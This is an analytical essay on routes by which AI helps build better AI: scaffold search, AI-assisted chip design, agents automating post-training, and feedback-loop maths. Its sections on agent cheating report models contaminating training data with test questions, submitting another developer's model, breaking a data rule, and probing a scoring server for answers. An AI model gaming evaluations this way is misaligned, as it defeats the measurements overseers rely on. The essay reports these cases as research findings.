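| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold but gained even more from the new one. The Polyglot scaffold raised each Claude model's score on that benchmark by only about one point, which could be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simple scaffold beat o3-mini in the elaborate one, so changing the model raised the score slightly more than 80 iterations of scaffold search did. The Polyglot scaffold probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

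AIDE²'s improvements carried over to other models. AIDE² tested its agents with Gemini 3 Flash during the search, but the FML-Bench gain, from 15.0 to 19.9, was measured with GPT-5.4.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can do well on current coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, but they expect tools, external memory, parallel work and independent checks to remain useful on harder tasks. This seems likely, because a model's weights do not contain the current contents of a file or the test results of a new program. A successor model seems much less likely to need reminders to plan, or to read an error message before trying again, than to need these aids.

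### From a better scaffold to a better successor

None of these searches changes a model's weights, so a better scaffold can improve a successor only indirectly, for example through better research. AlphaEvolve is a scaffold around Gemini models, and a faster kernel it found shortened Gemini's training. AIDE² targets research more directly because it compares agents on fixed budgets, which favours those that get more out of each dollar spent on experiments. If a company's researchers use such an agent to find a better learning rule, the successor benefits even without running inside that scaffold.

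The other way is through training data. An agent with a better scaffold leaves more records of successful work, including some on tasks it could not do before. A successor trained on those records may learn to work the same way without the elaborate scaffold. If it does, its weights have absorbed part of what the scaffold contributed, even though the scaffold appears to have lost its value. Records full of calls to an unusual tool are less useful if the successor will not have that tool.

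An agent could in principle also rewrite the script that trains its own model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions of the DGM could do this, but they left it out of their experiments because training a model takes so much computing power.

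## Designing and making the chips that AI runs on

A chip's circuits can't be changed after it is made, whereas an agent can rewrite its scaffold or undo a bad edit in minutes. AI companies still put effort into chip design because a chip that does more work per dollar or per unit of electricity makes later experiments and training runs cheaper.

### From specification to data centre

Engineers begin by specifying what the chip is for, how much memory it needs and how its parts exchange data. They then write a description of the circuits, called RTL (short for "register-transfer level"), in a language such as SystemVerilog. Logic synthesis turns the RTL into standard cells, which are ready-made designs for gates and other small circuits. Layout gives every cell and wire a position on the silicon.

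Engineers look for mistakes throughout this work, a process called verification. If a bug remains at "tape-out", when they send the finished layout to the factory, it can delay the chip by months, because the factory may have to make new masks (the patterns through which it prints the circuit) and start again.

新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's first chip, puts the usual design time for a high-performance custom chip at 18 to 24 months. The durations below are rough, since projects vary a lot and the stages before tape-out overlap.

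| Stage | Rough duration | Where AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3 to 6 months | Comparing possible designs |
| Circuit description | 6 to 12 months | Writing and rewriting RTL |
| Verification | 9 to 15 months | Writing tests and tracing failures |
| Layout | 6 to 9 months | Searching for better arrangements |
| Manufacture and packaging | 3 to 5 months | Diagnosing defects |
| Testing the first chips | 3 to 6 months | Debugging |
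| Volume production and installation | 6 months or more | Writing kernels for the new chip |

Some of the AI used in chip design is older than the current language models. According to the blog youngju.dev (2026), the design software company Cadence launched a tool called Cerebrus in September 2021. An engineer gives it the chip's register-transfer level (RTL) code, and a reinforcement learning agent repeatedly runs Cadence's synthesis, layout and timing programs, looking for settings that give the best combination of power, performance and area.

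### AlphaChip and the dispute about it

The best-known and most disputed use of AI in layout also dates from 2021. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described it in the journal *Nature*, and Google later named it AlphaChip. It decides where to put macros, the large components of a chip block, such as memories:

1. A neural network reads a list of the block's components and the connections between them.
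2. The network places the macros on a grid, one at a time.
3. Conventional software fits groups of standard cells around them.
4. A program estimates the length of the wires and how crowded the layout is, and combines these estimates into a score.
5. Training adjusts the network so that high-scoring placements become more likely.

The network trains on blocks from earlier chips before it starts on a new one. The Google team reported that the network took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. Google has used AlphaChip in three generations of its TPU chips. By the company's own figures, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in the first of these, with wires 3.2 per cent shorter than the engineers', and 25 blocks in the third, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter.

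Critics doubted that reinforcement learning deserved the credit. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's public code on openly available designs. A commercial tool usually did better, and so did simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the design worse. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, argued that the *Nature* paper had used weak baselines and that outsiders could not reproduce its main results because the TPU blocks were secret. He also objected that the method had used starting positions from commercial software.

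Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in 2024 in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They pointed out that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on earlier blocks, had used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience, and had stopped training too soon. They also reported that removing the starting positions did not make the layouts worse. *Nature* had attached a warning to the original paper in 2023, but removed the warning in 2024 after an investigation.

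The reply is convincing about the San Diego test, since practice on earlier blocks is central to the method. But Google didn't release a network that had practised this way until 2024, so the San Diego team could not have used it. Google's decision to manufacture the layouts is good evidence that they work, but it doesn't show that another program would have done worse on the same blocks. Outsiders still can't run that comparison. Even on Google's figures, the method shortens the wiring in parts of a chip by only a few per cent.

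### Smaller circuits in OpenAI's Jalapeño

Language models can work at an earlier stage, on the register-transfer level (RTL) code that describes a chip's logic. The main example is OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño. OpenAI designed its architecture, Broadcom turned the design into silicon, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026).

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes the changes its models had made. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), dates the first use of a model on Jalapeño to early 2025. The models redesigned the circuits that add, multiply and convert numbers. One new multiplier needed about 15 per cent less standard-cell area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder also needed about 15 per cent less area and still took two cycles.

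OpenAI estimates that the changes together cut standard-cell area by about 13 per cent in the vector unit, which processes lists of numbers, and by about 10 per cent in the matrix unit. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the new circuits work, but the percentages presumably come from comparing design files, because measuring them in silicon would have meant manufacturing the old version too.

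The chip as a whole shrank by less than 13 per cent, since much of it is memory, wiring and connections to other chips. If the vector unit's cells would otherwise have taken up 10 per cent of the chip and the matrix unit's 30 per cent, the saving would be 0.13 × 10 + 0.10 × 30 = 4.3 per cent of the chip's area. Designers can use the space for more calculating units, as OpenAI's team did.

Jalapeño is also fast, but its speed is little evidence of how much the AI contributed. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that at peak output the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems in the comparison. These figures are for the finished chip, including its memory, network and software, and OpenAI attributes the gains to designing all of these together. Nobody has published a comparison with a Jalapeño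 designed without AI.

The same problem affects OpenAI's claim about development speed. The company took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, about half the usual time or less, and credits its models with part of the time saved. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024, which makes the project still look fast but less extraordinary. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published their article, accepts that AI sped up the design but also points to heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very strong team. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also cites Broadcom's experience with silicon and packaging.

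Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs finished models but does not train new ones. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* therefore doesn't consider it a direct competitor to Nvidia's chips. Jalapeño could still help develop future AI models. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of answers, and Jalapeño could generate these. It could also run research agents, or take over inference work from chips that can train models.

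### Up to 14 per cent on parts of an AMD chip

OpenAI had designed Jalapeño from scratch, so its early circuits may have had plenty of room for improvement. AMD's results are more impressive because its engineers had been refining the circuits for years when OpenAI's models rewrote parts of the RTL for AMD's flagship graphics chip. The best result was a 14 per cent improvement in "PPA", a combined measure of power, performance and area. On important blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU, the improvement was less than 10 per cent.

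OpenAI says the graphics work was equivalent to about a year of normal progress and took under five months. OpenAI is the only source for this claim, and Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports it with the word "allegedly".

The 14 per cent gain in PPA (power, performance and area) could be entirely in area, in which case the circuit would run no faster. Another Chinese report, 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026), points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how the gain is split among the three. The figure is also the largest gain among selected blocks of the chip. If a block uses a fifth of the chip's power and a redesign cuts that block's power by 14 per cent, the whole chip uses 2.8 per cent less.

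The models themselves used Synopsys design software to check that the rewritten circuits still behaved as before, and to weigh power, speed and area against one another. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and others into files for later products. It has not said which products will contain the changes. Unlike the Jalapeño circuits, these circuits have no published results from finished chips, so the 14 per cent figure is still a software prediction.

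### How much of a chip can a model design?

OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, in 9,881 scored runs. In one task, a model had to change the existing RTL so that the processor did more work in the same time. In the other, it had to write a processor from a text specification. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors in the first task. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra with a similar budget of about 112,000 tokens per run.

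All five models did better when they started from scratch. One likely reason is that a new design could leave out features of the original, such as counters that record the processor's performance or some of its optional instructions. A design that is faster because it lacks these features is not better for a customer who needs them. OpenAI acknowledges that new designs could omit features, and wants future tests to include stricter requirements, limits on area, and timing checks after layout.

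Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released a harder benchmark in October 2026. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 per cent on it, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on reporting by The Information. Models can evidently improve circuits as part of an engineer's workflow long before they can do most of the engineer's job.

Anthropic's 15-person chip design team, announced in August 2026, already uses Claude for engineering and design. The company has not reported a finished chip, but it told investors that Claude shortens the work. Its engineers were comparing their progress with their own estimate of what the same job would take at a large designer such as Nvidia or AMD. Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

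Google also gives its TPU engineers early access to new Gemini models for designing and debugging chips. OpenAI and Synopsys are training a model, GPT-Synopsys, to operate professional design software. The model could do more of the checking and revision between versions of a circuit.

### What faster design does to the whole cycle

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and another 12 to manufacture, test and install. If AI halves the design time, the full cycle falls from 30 months to 21.

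| | Design | Manufacture and installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 18 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| Design time halved | 9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Instant design | 0 months | 12 months | 12 months |

Halving the time it takes to design a chip would shorten the cycle of designing and making it by 30 per cent, so a company could complete 5.7 cycles in ten years instead of four. If each generation of chips were twice as efficient as the last, efficiency would grow by about 49 per cent a year instead of 32. Even if an AI could design chips instantly, the rest of the cycle would still take a year, and training a leading model on the new chips would take about three more months.

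Jalapeño's schedule fits this pattern. Sixteen months from mid-2024 puts tape-out around autumn 2025. OpenAI had engineering samples running AI models in the lab by June 2026 and planned to begin deployment by the end of that year. *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. So the chip took about nine months to design and then more than a year to reach data centres in any quantity.

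Companies can offset some of the delay by overlapping generations. In August 2026, before Jalapeño had entered service, OpenAI was well into designing its successor and had begun a third chip. A team that starts a new design every nine months can release a chip every nine months. But each design still takes 21 months to reach a data centre, so the engineers must begin the next two before they know how well the first one works there.

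### Better chips and more chips

A company can get more computing power from better chips or from more of them. If a factory makes a million chips a year, a new design that is 20 per cent faster would raise its output to the equivalent of 1.2 million old chips. Adding a second factory of the same size and keeping the old design would raise total output to two million.

Davidson and colleagues treat improving chip technology and making more chips as separate feedback loops because they depend on different kinds of work. Improving the technology is mostly research and engineering, on manufacturing methods as well as circuits, while making more chips takes mines, transport, buildings and machines. The two overlap a little, since smaller circuits let a factory fit more chips on each wafer, the silicon disc it prints them on.

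A factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, although the first chips take months to finish. Replacing the chips already in use takes longer. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, and infer that printing as many new chips as had ever been made would take roughly a year. A company could upgrade its largest training runs sooner by giving them most of the new chips.

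They expect chip technology to be harder to automate than AI software. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices, and AI companies have little of it to train on. Many experiments also need a real factory. The OpenAI results come from the part of chip technology that is easiest to automate, where software can check a rewritten circuit without anyone having to make a chip.

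The potential gains are large, though. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of research effort on hardware has so far brought roughly five doublings in computing per dollar. They expect smaller gains in future, because some of that effort went into equipment rather than thinking and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. They still give a 65 per cent chance that a fully automated chip technology loop could keep accelerating by itself, without regulation or other human obstacles.

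### Why new factories take years

In the chip production loop, AI and robots build factories, the factories make chips, and the chips train better AI and run more robots. Today people do nearly all of the physical work, and it is slow. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

A chip factory needs clean rooms, very pure water and chemicals, and hundreds of specialised machines. Once the factory is built, engineers spend months adjusting the process until enough of the chips work. The most advanced chips also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars and contains mirrors and lasers that few suppliers can produce. ASML has typically delivered a few dozen a year.

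Finished chips also need electricity. Jalapeño's power rating is 700 watts, so a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run at most 1.4 million of them, and fewer because cooling and networking also use power. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years after requesting a grid connection. Data centre companies can avoid part of this wait by generating power on site, if they can get the turbines.

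Robots could shorten construction by working day and night, and AI engineers could find the causes of defects sooner. How much time this saves depends on the slowest supplier. For example, a factory might take 24 months to build, 10 to equip and 6 to adjust, or 40 in all, with lithography machines that are ordered when construction begins and arrive 24 months later. If AI and robots halve all three stages, the building is ready after 12 months, but the machines still don't arrive until month 24. Equipping and adjusting the factory takes another 8 months, so production starts after 32 months, not 20. To save more time, the robots would also have to speed up work at the lithography company and its suppliers.

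Making a chip also takes time that extra labour cannot remove. The factory builds the chip in dozens of layers and must finish each one before starting the next. Better scheduling could cut the time that wafers spend waiting for a free machine, but heating, coating and etching each layer would take as long as before unless engineers found a faster process.

Davidson and colleagues nevertheless think this loop is the most likely of the three to sustain acceleration once it is fully automated, with a probability of about 80 per cent. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if they also improve robot design, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could weaken the effect, although in the past innovation has more than made up for shortages. But a loop that takes four years to double its output grows by only 19 per cent a year at first, far below the recent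 growth in Nvidia's sales. Robots would have to build factories much faster than people do before this loop added much to the supply of chips. Davidson and colleagues also expect it to be the last of the three to be automated, partly because progress in robotics has been slow.

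## Models that train their successors directly

A model trains its successor directly when people give it only a goal and compute. The model chooses the data, writes the code, runs the training, judges the result and decides what to try next.

This route differs from the other six combined because the AI also decides what to do between steps. Suppose a training run ends with a disappointing score. The examples may be bad, the learning rate too high, or the method wrong for the task, and each problem would require a different next experiment. A company could have models that write excellent data and code and still need a researcher to choose among those explanations after every run. Agents that search for small architectures already make some of these choices, but within a procedure that people designed.

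### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out post-training from start to finish. Each agent received a base model, one benchmark to train it for, internet access and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. It got no starter code, training data or recommended settings. The researchers used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks. They forbade agents to train on the test questions, alter the test software or submit a different model. A language model checked for violations, and any run it flagged received the base model's score.

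In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, training timed out 38 per cent of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, added a missing configuration file, and used its last hour for another round of training. In the agent's final check, Gemma scored 37.3 per cent, up from zero. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

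The best agent overall was Claude Opus 4.6. These scores, in per cent, are averages over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in a plain prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Developer's official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
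| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Function calling, in which a model has to request a tool in exactly the right format, accounts for much of the success. On the other six benchmarks, ten hours of training did about as well as, or worse than, putting some examples in the untrained model's prompt. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, which a little training can fix.

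The official versions are a demanding baseline because their developers used expert teams and thousands of chip-hours to train them. They are also an odd baseline, because the developers wanted models that could do many things, while the agents had to raise only one score. This helps explain how GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, when Google's own version scores 67 per cent.

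Agents have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9 per cent, and the best agent in the later conference version of *PostTrainBench* scored 27.9. On Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 36.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 4.5 for the base model and 44.8 for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol thus closed 79 per cent of the gap between the two, whereas Opus 4.6 had closed 36 per cent across all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol came within three points of the official version in science and health advice, but in creative writing it scored 13.6 against the official version's 49.2.

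### Carrying out a plan and changing it

An average score doesn't show whether an agent chose a good approach or merely carried out its first idea well. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, separate the two by splitting an agent's shortfall:

total gap = (best possible score − best score the first strategy allows) + (best score the first strategy allows − score achieved)

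A strategy here means the training algorithm, the source of the data and the order of the training stages. Suppose the best possible score is 60, the first strategy could reach at most 45, and the agent reaches 40. Better debugging and tuning can then recover only 5 of the missing 20 points.

Lim and colleagues examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. The agents repaired failures and tuned settings competently, but they changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next, or 2.1 per cent. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by training all of the model's weights on example answers, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small add-on. Huxiu cites a similar result from another test, AI4AI-Bench, in which most agents did not change the core learning algorithm.

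The researchers then tried to find out what was missing, using Claude Opus 4.6 and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They gave the agent a journal for its results, a library of training advice and a second agent to diagnose problems. With this help, the first agent closed 75.1 per cent of the gap to the official version, up from 48.6 per cent. It accepted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details but none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. In one case, the first agent wrote a script for reinforcement learning, as advised, but never ran it.

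A single instruction from a person improved the agent's results. Lim and colleagues took a half-finished run, told one copy of the agent to switch strategy, and let another continue without instruction for the same remaining time. The redirected copy finished up to 17.44 points ahead. The agent could carry out the new strategy well once a person had chosen it, but an AI that trains its successor directly has to make that choice itself.

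Newer agents may be better at this. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 but didn't use them for these experiments, because the agents' results varied a lot or the agents trained on the test data. Developers could also train agents specifically for this skill. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates many post-training tasks, so that a model can learn from records of agents attempting them.

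### How the agents cheated

Rank and colleagues checked one batch of agents and found 23 cases of contaminated training data, across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them, in 84 runs. It copied test problems into its training scripts as "synthetic" examples, in one case changing only the function names. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's official model instead.

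About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted a rule against using OpenAI's models to generate training data. Around hour seven, after a string of bad results, it used them anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

They also suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, since the best agent cheated the most. But in their results Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no violations, so this is doubtful as a general rule. Cheating may depend more on the task and the instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports cheating in four of five preliminary post-training runs, but in none of the first runs with Karpathy's autoresearch.

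Contamination does more harm when an agent runs the whole process. An agent that trains its successor on the test questions loses its only measure of whether the successor has improved, and it will choose the next experiment using a meaningless score.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic gave agents a research question instead of a benchmark. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study the problem by letting a weak model stand in for the people. The weak model labels the training data, and a stronger model learns from those labels, mistakes included. The question is how far the student can surpass its teacher. Researchers measure this as

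performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

where the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over:

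1. Each agent started from a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing the weight given to parts of the data.
2. It thought of a method, wrote the code and trained the student, which took less than two hours per run.
3. It sent the student's predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned only a score.
4. It posted what it had learned on a shared forum and uploaded its code to a separate storage system, from which the other agents could download it.

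The agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, and computing and model use cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. They started with the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in only 112 hours. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test.

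Results on new tasks better show what the agents had discovered. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in programming. The programming figure was still about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made programming performance worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's production training system. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's own predictions, and corrects the labels before training. Performance improved by half a point, which could have been chance. The gain was small because Claude Sonnet 4's predictions on the production data were too weak to correct the labels much. They suspect that their way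 of extracting those predictions was too crude.

Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as a method that had recovered 78 per cent of the gap. If the technical report is right, the failure is weak evidence of how the method that recovered 97 per cent would perform at that scale.

People contributed more than the headline result suggests. They chose a problem with a single numerical score, which most problems in AI safety lack, and put considerable work into datasets that would be hard to game. Without the starting suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had. Detailed instructions made the results worse, as agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could first test an idea in a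 small experiment.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer, which was usually right. In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some extracted answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time, since a higher score meant the new prediction was correct. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected, but the agents found new ways to cheat after the tests were patched.

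### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested research judgment more directly, using its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had pursued a direction that set the work back before it recovered. Various models then read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. It preferred the proposals of Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

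The selection of moments favours the models, because Anthropic included only those at which the researcher was known to have chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time, though that selection favours the researcher.

A rough calculation combines the two. If detours make up a fraction d of all decisions, the judge would prefer the model in

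0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of cases. With d at one quarter, this is 31 per cent. The model would draw level only if more than two-thirds of researchers' decisions were detours, which seems unlikely at a successful laboratory. The calculation assumes that the two sets are typical of good and bad decisions, and that the 20 per cent figure holds for Mythos Preview.

The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge had to compare the known results of the researcher's choices with an estimate of what the proposals would have led to.

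### What people still do

Anthropic says that its staff supply goals for Claude and no longer need to supply the method. In the development of a leading model, people still have several jobs:

- They choose which problems to work on and which experiments deserve the compute.
- They design the evaluations and decide which results to believe.
- They recognise when an approach is a dead end.
- They review code, although an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change as well. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service.

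*Introducing Flint*, from the startup Recursive, describes a coding model with 40 billion parameters that people and agents built from scratch in under four months. The company's automated research system helped with nearly every part, including the data, the training recipe and the infrastructure. The project was much closer to building a whole model than a ten-hour test is, but people were still part of the team.

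Judgment also becomes more valuable as runs become more expensive. Wen and colleagues' agents could train a student in under two hours, see the score and try again, so a bad idea wasted little time. A developer cannot try hundreds of full-scale pretraining runs to see which works.

### Forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a probability of at least 60 per cent that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes a system that could be told to "Make a better version of yourself" and would do so completely autonomously. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has a related goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it reached its "research intern" goal on schedule. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, and both companies benefit from appearing close to success.

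Anthropic also describes how progress could stall. More compute and data may not give AI the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would require a new idea as important as the transformer. Shortages of chips or electricity could also cause a stall. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no skill it can measure has levelled off so far.

Others are more doubtful than Clark but don't give a probability of their own. Huxiu's September survey finds no public evidence that improved systems are better at making the next improvement. Rank and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that full automation of post-training was still out of reach, though they thought the gap might close faster than expected. They also cite interviews in which AI researchers disagreed substantially about when automation would arrive and named compute as a main constraint.

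Much of the disagreement is about how much research judgment matters. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. Wen and colleagues add that many varied attempts may make up for poor judgment. Their project supports this for problems with a clear score and experiments that need few resources. Lim and colleagues' results are evidence against it, because agents kept refining their first strategy unless somebody pushed them to vary their attempts.

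Clark's forecast is about what a system could do if asked, and a company that had such a system might decide not to use it that way. Huxiu quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab has yet solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep expanding at full speed.

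## The routes compared by latency, gain and legibility

The seven routes need to be compared by latency, gain and legibility together, because a route that takes years to feed back may still add much more than one that takes hours.

### Latency and gain

Latency includes all the waiting before the improved system can propose changes of its own. Suppose a model writes a faster kernel in an afternoon, engineers test it for a week, and the next training run starts a month later and takes three months. The latency is more than four months.

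Gain is the further improvement that each unit of improvement causes in the next cycle. If a company improves its AI by 10 per cent in one cycle and by another 8 percentage points in the next, but would have managed 5 of those 8 points without the first improvement, then the first improvement caused only 3 points and the gain is 3/10, or 0.3.

If the first improvement is a and the gain g stays the same, later cycles add ga, g²a and so on. After n cycles the total is

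a + ga + g²a + … + gⁿ⁻¹a = a(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g)

or simply na if g is exactly one. If g is below one, the total approaches a/(1 − g). If g is one or more, the total keeps growing until it reaches some limit.

The table compares a weekly loop that has a gain of 0.3 with an 18-month loop that has a gain of 1.1. Both begin with a 10 per cent improvement.

| Time since the start | Weekly loop, total | 18-month loop, total |
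|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 per cent | 0 |
| 4 weeks | 14.2 per cent | 0 |
| 18 months | 14.3 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 3 years | 14.3 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 6 years | 14.3 per cent | 46 per cent |

The fastest loop does not necessarily matter most, because the weekly loop produces almost no further gain after a month. But three years is a long time in AI, and a company might reasonably prefer the quick 14 per cent gain.

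A shorter cycle would bring the first loop to the same ceiling sooner. The second loop would benefit much more, because its additions grow at a rate of ln(g)/latency. With a gain (g) of 1.1, they grow by about 7 per cent a year if each cycle takes 18 months, and by 46 per cent a year if it takes three months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives the same rate as a limit for a whole research system, using a measure of gain that allows for research getting harder. More staff and chips speed up progress, but the feedback cannot compound faster than this limit unless the cycle gets shorter.

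Fast progress is poor evidence of a high gain, because a company can advance quickly by hiring people and buying chips while its gain stays below one. A gain that has only just passed one also looks like ordinary progress at first. Even a gain below one can bring milestones forward. In one of the paper's simulations, the gain never reaches one, but the feedback moves a distant capability milestone from 96 years away to 74. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so only the comparison between the two figures is of interest.

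Improvement in one route also causes improvement in others. Suppose each unit of improvement in code leads to 0.6 more units in code and, because faster training allows more experiments, 0.5 units in architectures. Suppose each unit of improvement in architectures likewise leads to 0.6 more units in architectures and 0.5 in code. Improvement in either route would die out by itself, but together the routes have a gain of 1.1, so improvement would keep growing. *Recursive Criticality* makes the same argument about organisations that learn from one another.

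Nobody has measured the gain of any single route, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rough estimate for AI research as a whole. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Judging by reported speed-ups of engineers, the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. In the paper's model, the loop's strength is proportional to this figure, so the estimate corresponds to a gain of about 0.6. The paper also finds signs that the figure has been rising.

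The same paper expects AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures. But some of the work that takes the fewest resources to check, such as speeding up kernels, has little room for improvement, whereas some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. Progress on such a route could be rapid at first and then stall.

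*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test that would measure gain more directly. Each successor must make a further improvement comparable to the one that produced it. The successor passes if it needs less work than its predecessor did, or if it achieves more with the same resources. Reaching a fixed score more easily isn't enough, because a successor that starts closer to that score has less left to do.

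### Three questions about legibility

A person may be able to read a change but not predict its effect or trace a later effect back to it, so these three aspects of legibility should be assessed separately.

| Change | Can a person read it? | Predict its effect? | Trace a later effect back to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code change | Yes, if it is short | Usually, with tests | Usually, by undoing it and running the program again |
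| A chip circuit | Yes, in a design language | Largely, by simulation | Harder once other designs reuse it |
| A million training examples | Any one of them, but not all | Poorly, without training a model | Only by training again without them |
| A grader's scores | The numbers, but often not the reasons | Poorly | Only by comparing versions of the grader |
| A set of weights | No | Only by testing the model | Rarely |

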